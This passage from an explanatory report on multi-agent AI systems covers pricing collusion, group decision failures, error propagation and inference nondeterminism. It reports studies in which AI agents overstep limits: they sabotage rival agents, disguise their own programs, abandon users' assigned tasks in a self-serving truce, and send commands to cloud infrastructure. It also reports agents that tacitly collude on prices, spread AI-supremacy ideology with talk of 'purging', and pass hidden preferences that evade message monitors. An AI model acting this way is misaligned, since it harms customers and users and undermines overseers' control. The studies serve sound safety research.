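Now suppose they compete every week with no end in sight, and each agent follows a simple rule: start at $25 and stay there as long as both shops charged $25 last week, but otherwise charge $20. A shop that cuts its price makes $250 instead of $225 in the first week, a gain of $25. After that it makes $200 instead of $225, a loss of $25 every week. Let δ be the value today of a dollar that arrives next week. The price cut does not pay if

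25 ≤ 25(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 25δ/(1 − δ),

which is true whenever δ is at least 0.5. Few businesses value next week's money at less than half of this week's, so both agents keep the price at $25. Customers pay 25 per cent more than under competition, although the agents have exchanged no messages and made no deal.

A test of one agent could easily miss this. If the tester simulates a rival that always charges $20, the agent soon charges $20 too and appears perfectly competitive.

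The calculation does not prove that prices will be high, because two agents that always charge $20 also have no reason to change. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) explains that the theory of repeated games describes which outcomes can last, but not which one a particular pair of agents will reach. An experiment is needed to find that out.

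Keppo and colleagues ran such experiments with agents built on DeepSeek-R1, an open model. The agents did not know the formula for demand and were prompted to maximise profit over either a long or a short horizon. Two long-horizon agents settled on prices about 22 per cent above the competitive level and, in explaining their choices, emphasised avoiding a price war. Two short-horizon agents priced competitively. Pairing a long-horizon agent with a short-horizon one raised prices 10 per cent above the competitive level, and the increase was 7 per cent when one agent had less access to its rival's past prices.

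Prices also depended on the number of sellers. With three long-horizon agents, prices rose 36 per cent above the competitive level, though the agents took longer to reach that point. The increase was only 11 per cent with four agents and 3 per cent with five.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* describes an experiment by Fish and colleagues in which agents' written reasoning influenced the prices they set. When the researchers inserted concerns about a price war into the agents' reasoning, the agents set significantly higher prices. Reasoning about undercutting the rival had the opposite effect. In other settings, an agent's stated reasons may have little to do with its choices.

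Bichler and colleagues found that the outcome also depends on how a firm sets up its agent. In their market, the cheaper seller gets all the customers, which normally drives prices down almost to cost. Agents could still keep prices high when they read the full price history, including the rival's prices, and set a new price every period. Other agents read only a summary of past results and, once every 25 periods, chose how likely they were to charge each price. When two of these agents competed, prices moved towards the competitive level. An auditor who examined only the model and the prompt could miss the difference.

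Anthropic tested groups of three to eight Claude agents that all paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic describes this as collusion too, but matching prices do not prove it, since sellers with the same costs may also charge the same price when they compete fiercely. How far the prices were above cost matters more, and Anthropic does not report this. The results from Keppo and colleagues are stronger evidence that agents can keep prices high without exchanging messages.

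German petrol stations began to adopt pricing software widely in 2017. According to Hammond and colleagues, adoption raised profit margins by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) adds that margins rose only after both firms had adopted the software. Examining one station's software alone would have revealed no problem. The finding shows that such effects can occur outside the laboratory, although these were not language-model agents.

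### Information that never reaches the group

A group can also fail because no agent combines what its members know. Anthropic studied this with a design that psychologists call a hidden profile. Four agents discussed two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then voted. The facts known to all four agents pointed to the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent pointed to the right one.

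Anthropic ran 400 episodes per model. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, but groups on the other models did so only 17 to 36 per cent of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. The groups that chose wrongly therefore had the information and the ability to use it, but went wrong in discussion. Human groups often fail in the same way. People mostly talk about what everybody already knows, and someone with a contrary fact may not mention it or may drop it once the others agree.

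Paliskara and colleagues found that a team of agents can fail a patient even when one agent has all the facts. In half of their clinic scenarios, information about an urgent patient arrived over several calls, and different agents could receive different pieces. When Opus 5 teams failed such a patient, at least one agent had all the facts by the end in 80 per cent of cases. In 57 per cent, the agent handling the patient had them all by its last action and still did not arrange a suitable appointment. Sonnet 5 teams had more trouble gathering the information, and at least one agent had all the facts for only 47 per cent of the patients they failed.

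Agents sometimes did better when they could not message one another. Across the clinic scenarios, Opus 5 agents without messaging succeeded in 81 per cent of cases, compared with about 70 per cent for those with it. Agents without messaging could still pass on information through the shared patient notes and calendar, which both groups could read.

In the group orders, the problem was often timing. In at least 94 per cent of runs, somebody had sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had received it before ordering in only 47 to 67 per cent. Paliskara and colleagues then repeated the failed runs, but blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. The group honoured the request in 73 per cent of the Opus 5 runs and 62 per cent of the Sonnet 5 runs. Repeating the failed runs without the block gave 46 and 30 per cent, so only the difference is due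 to the block. Letting only a lead agent check out was no better than a plain repeat. A safety lead had helped teams a lot on the sepsis task, but a lead does not help much if it places the order before the messages reach it.

Telling agents to trust one another more would create a different risk. In another Anthropic test, an agent chose routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The agent received no warning, but it could detect the lies by comparing reports. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while accuracy for the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent. A group that listens to a lone dissenter will do better in the hidden-profile test, but it may also be easier for one lying agent to mislead.

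### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic's conflict experiment combined private information with feedback. Three copies of a Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first, none knew the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours.

Each instruction was harmless by itself, but at most one of the three could succeed. Each agent's work undid the others'. The agents soon took this for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage one another. They locked one another out of the system, shut down one another's programs and disguised their own. Each attack gave the others more reason to believe that they faced an enemy.

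The outcome depended heavily on the model. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce. In many of the truces, the agents worked out that the others had different instructions, apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in.

The 98 per cent figure is encouraging, but it measures only how episodes ended. Some of those truces came after one agent had shut the others out and then reversed its action. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to test the speed of a version in each language and keep the winner. The agent working in Rust proposed this contest because it expected Rust to win, and its reasoning included a warning not to appear to be picking a favourable measure. The other two agents then gave up their assigned tasks, and *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the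 Users Still Lose?* (2026) points out that this resolved the dispute by abandoning what two of the three users wanted. Two users had to be disappointed in any case, but the users or a manager should have decided which two.

The same commentary warns against using these figures to estimate how often agents fight in practice. The researchers deliberately assigned incompatible tasks, gave every agent full control of the machine, and used only Claude models. Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had observed in real use, but gives no details.

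### Which failures shrink as models improve

In 2025 Hammond and colleagues expected miscoordination to become less common as AI systems got better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They thought conflict and collusion might get worse, because in those cases the agents' goals work against the outcome people want. The later experiments only partly support these expectations.

Better models seem to benefit more from working together. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects and review one another's findings. The Mythos Preview group found 266 flaws, while the Opus 4.8 group found 41. Mythos Preview agents that worked independently, each on an assigned part of the code, found 21.

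Comparing the group's 266 findings with the independent agents' 21 is not quite fair, because the group processed about four times as much text and could search anywhere. About half of its findings came from outside the areas assigned to the independent agents. Inside those areas, the two methods found roughly the same number of flaws for the same amount of text. Even so, the group found many flaws that the independent agents missed, since only 12 turned up in both searches, and its agents built their own tools and learned to specialise.

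Finding flaws is easy to divide among agents because one agent's miss does not spoil another's work. Anthropic also had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game, where the parts have to fit together. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 code changes and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but few were accepted, often because they clashed. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent stayed in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got most of their changes accepted. All the games were bad, and appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

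A model can score higher than another on a shared task and still do worse as a team than as a single agent. On the computing budget, Opus 5 did better than Sonnet 5 in both arrangements, but its teams scored less than half as much as a single Opus 5 agent. In the clinic scenarios where each patient gave all the facts in one call, the Opus 5 team trailed its coordinator by 12 points, while the Sonnet 5 team trailed its coordinator by fewer than 4.

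The results on conflict are mixed. Mythos 5 was much better than older models at reaching a truce, contrary to what Hammond and colleagues feared. But Anthropic found that its more capable models could also take forceful action more quickly, and often locked others out before making peace. If the agents had been taking actions that nobody could reverse, such as making payments or deleting records, an apology afterwards would not have undone the harm.

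There is less reason to expect collusion to shrink. Simple learning programs can already collude, and Keppo and colleagues found that a large model paired with a smaller one raised prices by 21 per cent, almost as much as two large ones. The larger model set the high price and the smaller one followed. High prices also benefit an agent's owner, so there is no reason to expect an agent to stop colluding as it gets better at its assigned job. Keppo and colleagues did find that GPT-5-mini agents responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion, but the sellers who would have to write those instructions profit from the higher prices.

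## How do errors spread, and why do agents fail together?

An error can reach several agents in three ways. In a cascade, one agent's faulty output becomes another's input. For example, the lamp shop's forecasting agent misreads a sales file, so the buying agent orders too many lamps. In false agreement, agents adopt one another's view, so a claim that nobody has checked appears to have everyone's support. In a common failure, agents go wrong separately for the same reason, such as a shared model, prompt, tool or data source. For example, the forecasting and approval agents might both read the same corrupted file.

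Cascades and common failures need different remedies. A checker placed between two agents can stop a cascade, but it won't stop a common failure if it has the same weakness as the agents it checks.

### Errors that pass down a chain

Suppose a task has ten steps and any failed step ruins the result. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the whole task succeeds about 90 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰). If each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time, the task succeeds only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰).

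This calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that no later agent repairs an earlier error, so it can be far too pessimistic. Suppose an agent that receives sound work spoils it 5 per cent of the time, while an agent that receives faulty work repairs it half the time. Let *w* be the share of work that is faulty. It settles at the level where new errors balance repairs:

0.05(1 − w) = 0.5w, so w = 0.05/0.55 ≈ 0.09.

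After ten steps, the chain is right about 91 per cent of the time instead of 60.

The calculation can also understate the risk, because it counts failed runs but not how much damage each one does. In 2025 Reid and colleagues gave an invented example of a manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". The procurement agent places rush orders of materials for 105,000 units, the planning agent moves workers from other products and books overtime, and the logistics agent reserves trucks and warehouses in three states. Only the forecasting agent has made a mistake, but each of the other agents adds to its cost.

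A human colleague might have questioned the forecast, but Reid and colleagues think that language-model agents typically accept such input. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a sequence of agents that had to estimate a probability. The later agents committed to a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence.

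*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, which are software kits for building agent teams, and sorts the failures into 14 types in three groups. Problems with the system's design, such as agents repeating steps or losing the conversation history, made up 44.2 per cent of failures. Misalignment between agents, such as one agent restarting a conversation, made up 32.3 per cent. The remaining 23.5 per cent were verification failures, where agents checked the output badly or not at all.

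More than half of the failures therefore arose between agents or in checking their work, and testing one agent at a time would largely miss them. The exact shares are less useful today because most of the traces come from models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 generation, and newer models may fail in different proportions. The labels record what went wrong in a trace but not how far the error spread before anyone could have caught it.

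### Arrangements that catch errors or spread them

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. They tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave teams and single agents the same computing budget. Independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for a team with an orchestrator.

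| Arrangement | Who exchanges messages | Error amplification in traces | Tasks completed | Failed tasks relative to single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | nobody | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | nobody | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | every agent with every other | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | orchestrator with each agent, plus some agents with one another | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
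| Centralised | orchestrator with each agent | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

The 17.2 is an estimate, taken from the text of the traces, of the extra work that coordination failures cause, and doesn't mean 17 times as many mistakes. The last column, calculated from the completion rates, shows that independent teams failed only 1.18 times as often as single agents. Kim and colleagues put this ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3 across arrangements, slightly more than the averages imply. After they accounted for other team features, such as overhead, the amplification factor had no significant effect on performance.

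The independent team was also an unusually weak design, because a program joined its agents' answers together without comparing them or taking a vote. Its poor score is evidence against combining unchecked work, but we can infer little from it about independent agents whose answers go to a vote.

Checking caught errors in the other three arrangements, where an orchestrator or the agents themselves reviewed the work. The rate of factual errors was on average 22.7 per cent lower than for a single agent. Agents left out needed context in 8.3 per cent of cases with an orchestrator, compared with 24.1 per cent in independent teams. But teams also used much of their budget on messages, which may be why they did not complete more tasks despite making fewer factual errors. In hybrid teams, coordination also broke down in 12.4 per cent of cases, compared with 1.8 per cent in centralised teams.

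*From Spark to Fire* (2026) gives a less favourable picture of central coordination. It models errors like an infection and finds that they spread through a team quickly when a central agent connects the others, and more slowly in decentralised teams. In the model, an error starts to grow if

βρ > δ,

where β is the rate at which an agent picks up the error from a neighbour, δ is the rate at which an agent gets rid of it, and ρ measures how well connected the network is. If six agents all talk to one another, ρ is 5. If each agent then has a 10 per cent chance per round of dropping the error, the error takes hold once the chance of passing it on exceeds 2 per cent per contact.

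The two findings are compatible if it matters where the error starts. *Corrupting Ties* (2026) tested this by planting a bias in different members of a team with one central agent and four outer ones. When the bias was in the central agent, the measured divergence in the outer agents' decisions was about 27 per cent. Planting it in one, two or three outer agents hardly changed the central agent's final decision. A central agent can filter out other agents' errors and still spread its own, so a test that plants errors only in the outer agents will make the team look safer than it is.

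The evidence on dense connections is less clear. In *Corrupting Ties*, dense connections limited the spread of bias, perhaps because each agent received messages from many unaffected neighbours. *From Spark to Fire* reports rapid spread in highly connected teams. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) cites the same earlier study for both the claim that dense networks spread errors less and the claim that sparse ones do. An operator can't safely assume either without testing the specific team.

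### When a vote helps

Taking a vote is a common way to guard against one agent's mistake. Suppose three agents judge whether an invoice is genuine, and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two agents err or when all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028.

The vote cuts the error rate from 10 per cent to 2.8 per cent.

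Now suppose that about half of each agent's errors have a common cause, such as a misleading phrase that all three misread. This happens in 5 per cent of cases. In the other 95 per cent, each agent errs on its own 5 per cent of the time. Each agent's total error rate is still almost 10 per cent (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975), but the majority is now wrong with probability

0.05 + 0.95 × (3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³) = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00725 ≈ 0.057.

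The common cause doubles the vote's error rate to 5.7 per cent, although each agent is as accurate as before. Adding voters hardly helps, because no number of them can bring the rate below 5 per cent. With five agents, the majority is wrong 5.1 per cent of the time, compared with 0.9 per cent if errors are independent.

Unanimity also becomes weaker evidence. A unanimous verdict from three agents is wrong about once in 730 cases when their errors are independent, but about once in 17 with the common cause. In a fraud-detection example from Reid and colleagues, five agents built on one base model all misread the same kind of wording. Because all five agree, the system reports high confidence that a fraudulent transaction is legitimate.

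A tester can find out which calculation applies by giving two agents the same cases separately and counting how often both are wrong. If each agent is wrong on 10 per cent of cases, both should be wrong on about 1 per cent if their errors are independent, and on about 5 per cent if they share the common cause described above. Testing the agents on different cases cannot show this difference.

### Agents that talk each other into it

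Copying removes the benefit of a vote. If the second and third agents always repeat the first agent's answer, the majority is wrong 10 per cent of the time, as often as a single agent.

Reid and colleagues call agents' tendency to agree with one another conformity bias, and link it to language models' habit of agreeing with whoever they are talking to. Each agent that agrees adds pressure on the rest, so the group can become confident in a claim that no member was sure of at the start. This is more likely when the first agent to speak is articulate or the prompt asks for consensus. Voting doesn't prevent it if agents can see one another's votes.

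*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* reports a case where mutual criticism, which is supposed to expose errors, instead suppressed a correct minority view through pressure to align with the others. The hidden-profile groups described earlier failed in a similar way when their members kept quiet about decisive facts.

False agreement and common failure can produce identical final answers, but comparing the agents' answers before and after discussion can tell them apart. Discussion caused the error if the agents were right separately and wrong together, but not if they were already wrong before they talked. This comparison requires a record of each agent's answer from before the discussion, which a log of the final vote does not contain.

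### Different models, same choice

Reid and colleagues warn that building a team from different models may do less to prevent agents from failing together than it seems to, because models from different companies have similar designs and training methods, and overlapping training data.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) provides some evidence for this concern, and also shows that a shared input can make agents fail together. Each of 16 agents had to complete one job before a deadline, using either of two simulated servers, A and B. Server A broke down and later recovered, but the status report was two rounds out of date and still listed it as unavailable. The agents could not talk to one another and were instructed to complete only their own jobs.

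Agents already had difficulty discovering that server A had recovered. In one controlled test, 12 agents that had seen only server B in use had to choose between A and B. With the basic instructions or a reminder of the rules, none tried A in 1,152 decisions by two models. When the researchers added 69 words explaining that A might recover, and the status report also made clear how old its data was, 99 per cent of Claude Haiku 5.5 agents and 58 per cent of GPT-6 Luna agents tried A.

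The next test gave nine remaining agents a record of one successful job on server A, with one round to go. A could complete six jobs and B two, so a group could complete eight if its agents split well between the servers. Five models each played 24 such groups, making 216 decisions per model. GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 each sent between 212 and 216 of their 216 requests to A, so they completed about six jobs per group and left B almost unused. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured B and completed an average of 4.88 jobs per group.

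Each agent had reason to choose A, because the record showed that A was working. But if the other eight all chose A, an agent had a two-in-three chance of succeeding at A and would have been certain to succeed at B. Because the nine agents received identical prompts and could not see one another's choices, they had no basis for deciding which of them should choose B. If each had chosen at random, with about a 74 per cent chance of picking A, the group would have completed 7.40 jobs on average.

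Four models from two companies therefore behaved almost identically. A team that mixed GPT and Claude agents would probably have crowded onto A, as the team of copies did. Similarly, most of Anthropic's simultaneous agents picked the same branch name. This result covers the models' choices in only one situation, and their errors on other tasks may match more or less closely.

### What a random number changed

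Ezaki and colleagues then added a number to each agent's prompt without explaining what it was for. In some groups all nine agents saw the same number, and in others each saw a different one. Each number appeared equally often in both conditions, so the conditions used the same set of prompts and differed only in how the agents were grouped. The table gives the average number of jobs completed, out of eight.

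| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different number for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol agents chose A in 160 of 216 decisions when groups shared a number and in 158 when they did not. Someone who looked only at individual choices would have seen almost no difference, yet the groups with different numbers completed over two more jobs each. Sharing a number meant that agents in the same group tended to make the same choice. In 17 of the 24 groups that shared a number, everyone chose A, and in the other seven most chose B, which could complete only two jobs.

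The remedy depends on the model. Haiku agents ignored the numbers, and in a related test Opus refused a third of the requests that contained a number. Haiku agents also still chose A every time when told how many competitors they had. An explicit rule that sent agents with low numbers to B worked for Haiku, but it lowered Luna's result from 6.25 to 5.25 because many of the agents that the rule left free to choose also went to B.

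Acting alike is dangerous when the task needs agents to differ. Sending everyone to A did no harm when only six jobs remained, or when the agents had another round to try again.

Mixing models has not reliably improved performance. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on a web-research benchmark. Mixed teams with an orchestrator scored an average of 12.6 percentage points lower than teams built entirely on the stronger model, while decentralised mixed teams scored 2 points higher. These tests measured how many tasks the teams completed, not whether their members failed on the same cases, so a mixed team could still be worth using where a shared mistake would have serious consequences.

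### Ideas that spread between agents

Agents can pass on goals and beliefs as well as factual errors. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that spread because agents that adopt them try to convert others. They put six coding agents on a shared project. One agent's system prompt (its standing instructions) promoted an idea, and that agent could only message the others. After 30 turns, they counted an agent as infected if its memory file clearly argued for the idea.

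Two of the ideas, concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems, were harmless and spread widely. The other two, the dominance of one country and the supremacy of AI over humans, were harmful, and their spread depended on the model. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen 3.5 model were susceptible to the idea of AI supremacy, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 were immune.

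Infected Gemini agents abandoned their coding task, wrote the ideology into shared files and discussed "purging" agents that had not joined. More serious actions were rare. In one of 20 trials, an agent sent commands to the service that controls its cloud machine, but caused no real harm.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested how far an idea could spread among strangers. Agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then kept only what they had saved in files. If an idea is passed on in a fraction *p* of meetings, the number of agents carrying it grows when each carrier meets more than 1/*p* others, which is more than five when *p* is 20 per cent.

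Some ideas survived ten such meetings, but many changed along the way. A message about agents' dependence on American technology turned into one about their dependence on the Linux operating system and a type of processor. It spread just as well after losing its political content. A filter that searched for the original message would miss the later versions, though they may be harmless.

Papadopoulos and colleagues found these ideas by an evolutionary search, in which a language model repeatedly altered the prompts and kept those that spread best. The experiments therefore show what a deliberate attacker might achieve, but do not estimate how often such ideas arise by themselves. A brief warning in the system prompt made agents almost completely immune to these ideas. The researchers conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

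A warning about persuasion may help less when nobody is openly persuading. In language models, a preference for a certain number can go along with a preference for something unrelated. For example, favouring the number 613 makes the small open model Qwen2.5-7B more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal. Weckbecker and colleagues told the first of six agents in a chain to love such a number and pass the message along, then asked every agent for its favourite animal. They discarded the rare conversations that mentioned the animal linked to that number.

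The preference weakened with distance but did not disappear. With the most effective number, the agent next to the source named the lion about 25 times as often as it did after a conversation about random numbers, and the last agent named it about six times as often. Across ten animals, the effect at the end of the chain was statistically significant for three. A monitor that searched the messages for mentions of lions would not have detected the preference.

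The effect on truthfulness was much smaller. In a chain of three agents, Weckbecker and colleagues compared numbers linked to truthful answers with numbers linked to false ones. On a test of common misconceptions, the average difference in scores was 1.0 percentage point for the first agent and 0.4 for the third. Talking about numbers at all had a larger effect, lowering scores by 4 to 8 points from the model's normal 78.7 per cent.

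The link between a number and an animal is specific to each model. In a team of different models, an agent might pick up the preference for 613 without any new preference for lions. Mixing models should offer some protection against hidden signals of this kind, though it probably would not have prevented the crowding onto server A.

### Failures that cross organisations

Errors can spread between firms as well as within them, and agents in different firms can fail from a shared cause. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares failures between agents with different owners to the list of failures that Cemri and colleagues compiled. Some failures on that list, such as losing a shared conversation history, do not occur when each agent keeps its own records. Other failures are not on the list, because they arise only when agents hold private information and answer to different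 people. In 2026 Reid and colleagues warned that some failures between organisations are outside any single organisation's control.

A failure is a systemic risk when it could harm a large part of society or bring down a whole system, such as a power grid or a financial market. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) looks for such risks in two invented scenarios. In an electricity grid run largely by AI agents, it identifies tacit collusion and herding, in which trading agents make the same moves and prices become volatile. In a welfare system, it identifies "implicit social scoring", an unplanned rating of citizens that emerges from the agents' interactions.

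The scenarios contain no measurements, so we cannot use them to estimate how likely any of this is, but the experiments described above make herding plausible. Suppose thousands of households have agents that charge their cars when electricity is cheap, and all receive the same forecast of a low price at 2 a.m. If the agents respond like those that crowded onto server A, they will create a peak in demand at an hour when demand was expected to be low.

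Shared dependence can raise the risk of a disaster without changing the average number of failures. Suppose 100 firms each use an agent that fails on one day in 100, so that on average one agent fails each day. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more agents fail on the same day is less than one in a million. If all the agents depend on one model and fail only when it does, all 100 fail together on one day in 100 and none fail on the other days. Each firm's own records would look the same in both cases, so someone would have to compare failure dates across firms to tell them apart.

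## Where does the randomness come from, and can it be removed?

If the lamp shop runs its agents twice on the same sales file, they may place a different order the second time. Some of this variation is deliberate, because language models usually choose their words partly by chance. Some comes from rounding in the computer that runs the model, and some comes from outside the model, for example when a website has changed or a message arrives late. A developer can remove much of this variation from a test, but a repeatable test suits some purposes better than others.

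### How a model picks the next word

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The software then turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token. A token *i* with score *zᵢ* has probability

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T),

where the sum runs over all the tokens and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how often lower-scoring tokens win.

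Say the buying agent is about to name a supplier, and only two tokens have a real chance: "Acme", with a score of 2, and "Brightway", with a score of 1.

| Temperature | Chance of "Acme" | Chance of "Brightway" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 38% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.005% |

At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score instead. The agent should then pick Acme every time.

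Developers can also get the same choice twice by fixing the seed, the starting number a computer uses to generate "random" numbers. The same seed produces the same sequence. Developers can't always use these settings, and *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) notes that some current frontier models may not accept a temperature. Both methods also rely on the model producing the same scores each time, which it often doesn't.

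### Why temperature zero is not enough

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest, so the order of addition can affect the result. For example, a computer that kept only three digits and added 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right would get 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 would give 1,000 again. If it added the 4s first, it would get 8, and then 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but a model's scores come from a very large number of such sums, so the order can still change them slightly.

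Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, showed that when a language model generates text, the order in which a graphics chip combines additions does not depend on which ones finish first. Many engineers had thought that this was why the order varied, because the chip does many additions at once. The lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip and got exactly the same result each time.

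The variation comes from the number of requests the server is handling. A server collects requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch and processes them together. The small programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide up a sum in whatever way is fastest for that batch size. A busier server can therefore add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the rounding. The content of other customers' requests doesn't affect the answer.

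At temperature zero, if Acme scores 2 and Brightway scores 1, a tiny change in the scores doesn't affect which supplier the agent names. If they score 1.5000 and 1.4999, the same change can put Brightway ahead, and the agent names Brightway instead. Everything it writes afterwards then continues from text that names a different supplier.

Thinking Machines Lab measured this effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It received 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then, in the sentence about Feynman's birth, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are correct, but the answers split many more times after that.

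The lab fixed this by making the kernels batch-invariant, which means they add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after the lab improved one kernel.

### What identical output costs

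Software for serving models soon adopted the idea. Later in September 2025, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) described a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used serving program. SGLang's main alternative, vLLM, now has a deterministic mode too.

Making one request deterministic can slow every request in its batch. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured a server that produced 931 tokens per second for 11 simultaneous requests. When one of the 11 needed deterministic output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the speed fell to 415 tokens per second. Their alternative generates text at full speed, recomputes it in a fixed order, and goes back to the last matching token if the two versions differ. More than half the requests never needed this correction. *CoRun* (2026) found that batch-invariant kernels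 could cut a server's output by up to 74 per cent. Its method instead pads batches to a fixed size so that the standard kernels behave consistently.

By November 2026, removing this randomness slowed at least some open models only slightly. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that much of the variation comes from the server switching between kernels as the load changes. Its system fixes the few values that determine which kernel the server uses. On models with 30 billion and 70 billion parameters, each token took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as with standard settings, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM.

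Xin and colleagues also measured how much a server's load alone affects a model's output. They gave the smaller model 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of load, with standard settings and temperature zero. The wording changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. Accuracy stayed between 93.7 and 94.0 per cent because the changes mostly cancelled out, so a developer who looked only at the average score would not have noticed the changes.

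Detent's guarantee covers one model on one deployment with one set of fixed values. A server that splits the same model across a different number of chips may give different answers. Values chosen for one kind of traffic can also slow the server on another, in the worst case making it take over four times as long. Most importantly, the server's operator has to install Detent, so a developer who rents a model from a provider can't switch it on.

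A developer who only needs repeatable tests may have a simpler option. *Causal Agent Replay* reports that a local model with a fixed seed reproduces its outputs exactly when it handles one request at a time.

### Timing, tools and memory

Even with perfectly repeatable models, a team of agents could behave differently on each run. For example, two buying agents might share a budget with $500 left, and each might want to place a $400 order. If the first agent records its order before the second checks the balance, the second has to stop. If both check the balance before either records an order, both place their orders and the team overspends by $300. A slightly slower reply from a supplier's website could determine which happens.

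Programmers call this a race condition. *S-Bus* (2026) defines it for agents as a case where two agents read the same version of shared data and both write to it without rereading it after the first change. According to *CoAgent* (2026), current systems avoid such conflicts by running one agent at a time, giving each agent its own part of the data, or giving each agent a copy and merging the copies at the end.

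It is unclear how often races cause problems in practice. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) found that two agent frameworks, LangGraph and Letta, both fetch fresh data when an agent starts to generate its output, which rules out one type of race between agents. Timing can still matter without that type of race. In the group-order experiment described earlier, agents often placed the order before a special request reached them.

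Tools and websites can also respond differently when a run is repeated. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded a run in which Wikipedia's data service answered normally. When they repeated part of the run, the service refused because it had received too many requests.

Stored memory has a similar effect. If the buying agent saves a note that Acme delivered late, the next run starts from a different state, even if the sales file is the same. This isn't randomness, but a tester who doesn't inspect the memory sees only that the same file led to a different order. A silent model update, like the one in Bhardwaj's support-ticket example, is just as hard to notice. A fixed seed doesn't help, because it repeats the random draws but not the scores.

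Huo and colleagues point out that, with so many possible causes, a developer may not be able to tell whether a test failed because of a real defect, chance or a change in the environment. They found no framework that manages variation across prompts, models, tools, memory and outside services together. Security guidance has a similar gap. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) scored 16 security frameworks on nine categories of risk, and non-determinism had the lowest average score, 1.23 on a three-point scale. The score does not measure how much harm results, and it is only a rough guide to what the frameworks leave out because they used generative AI to help compile the list of threats.

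### How small differences add up

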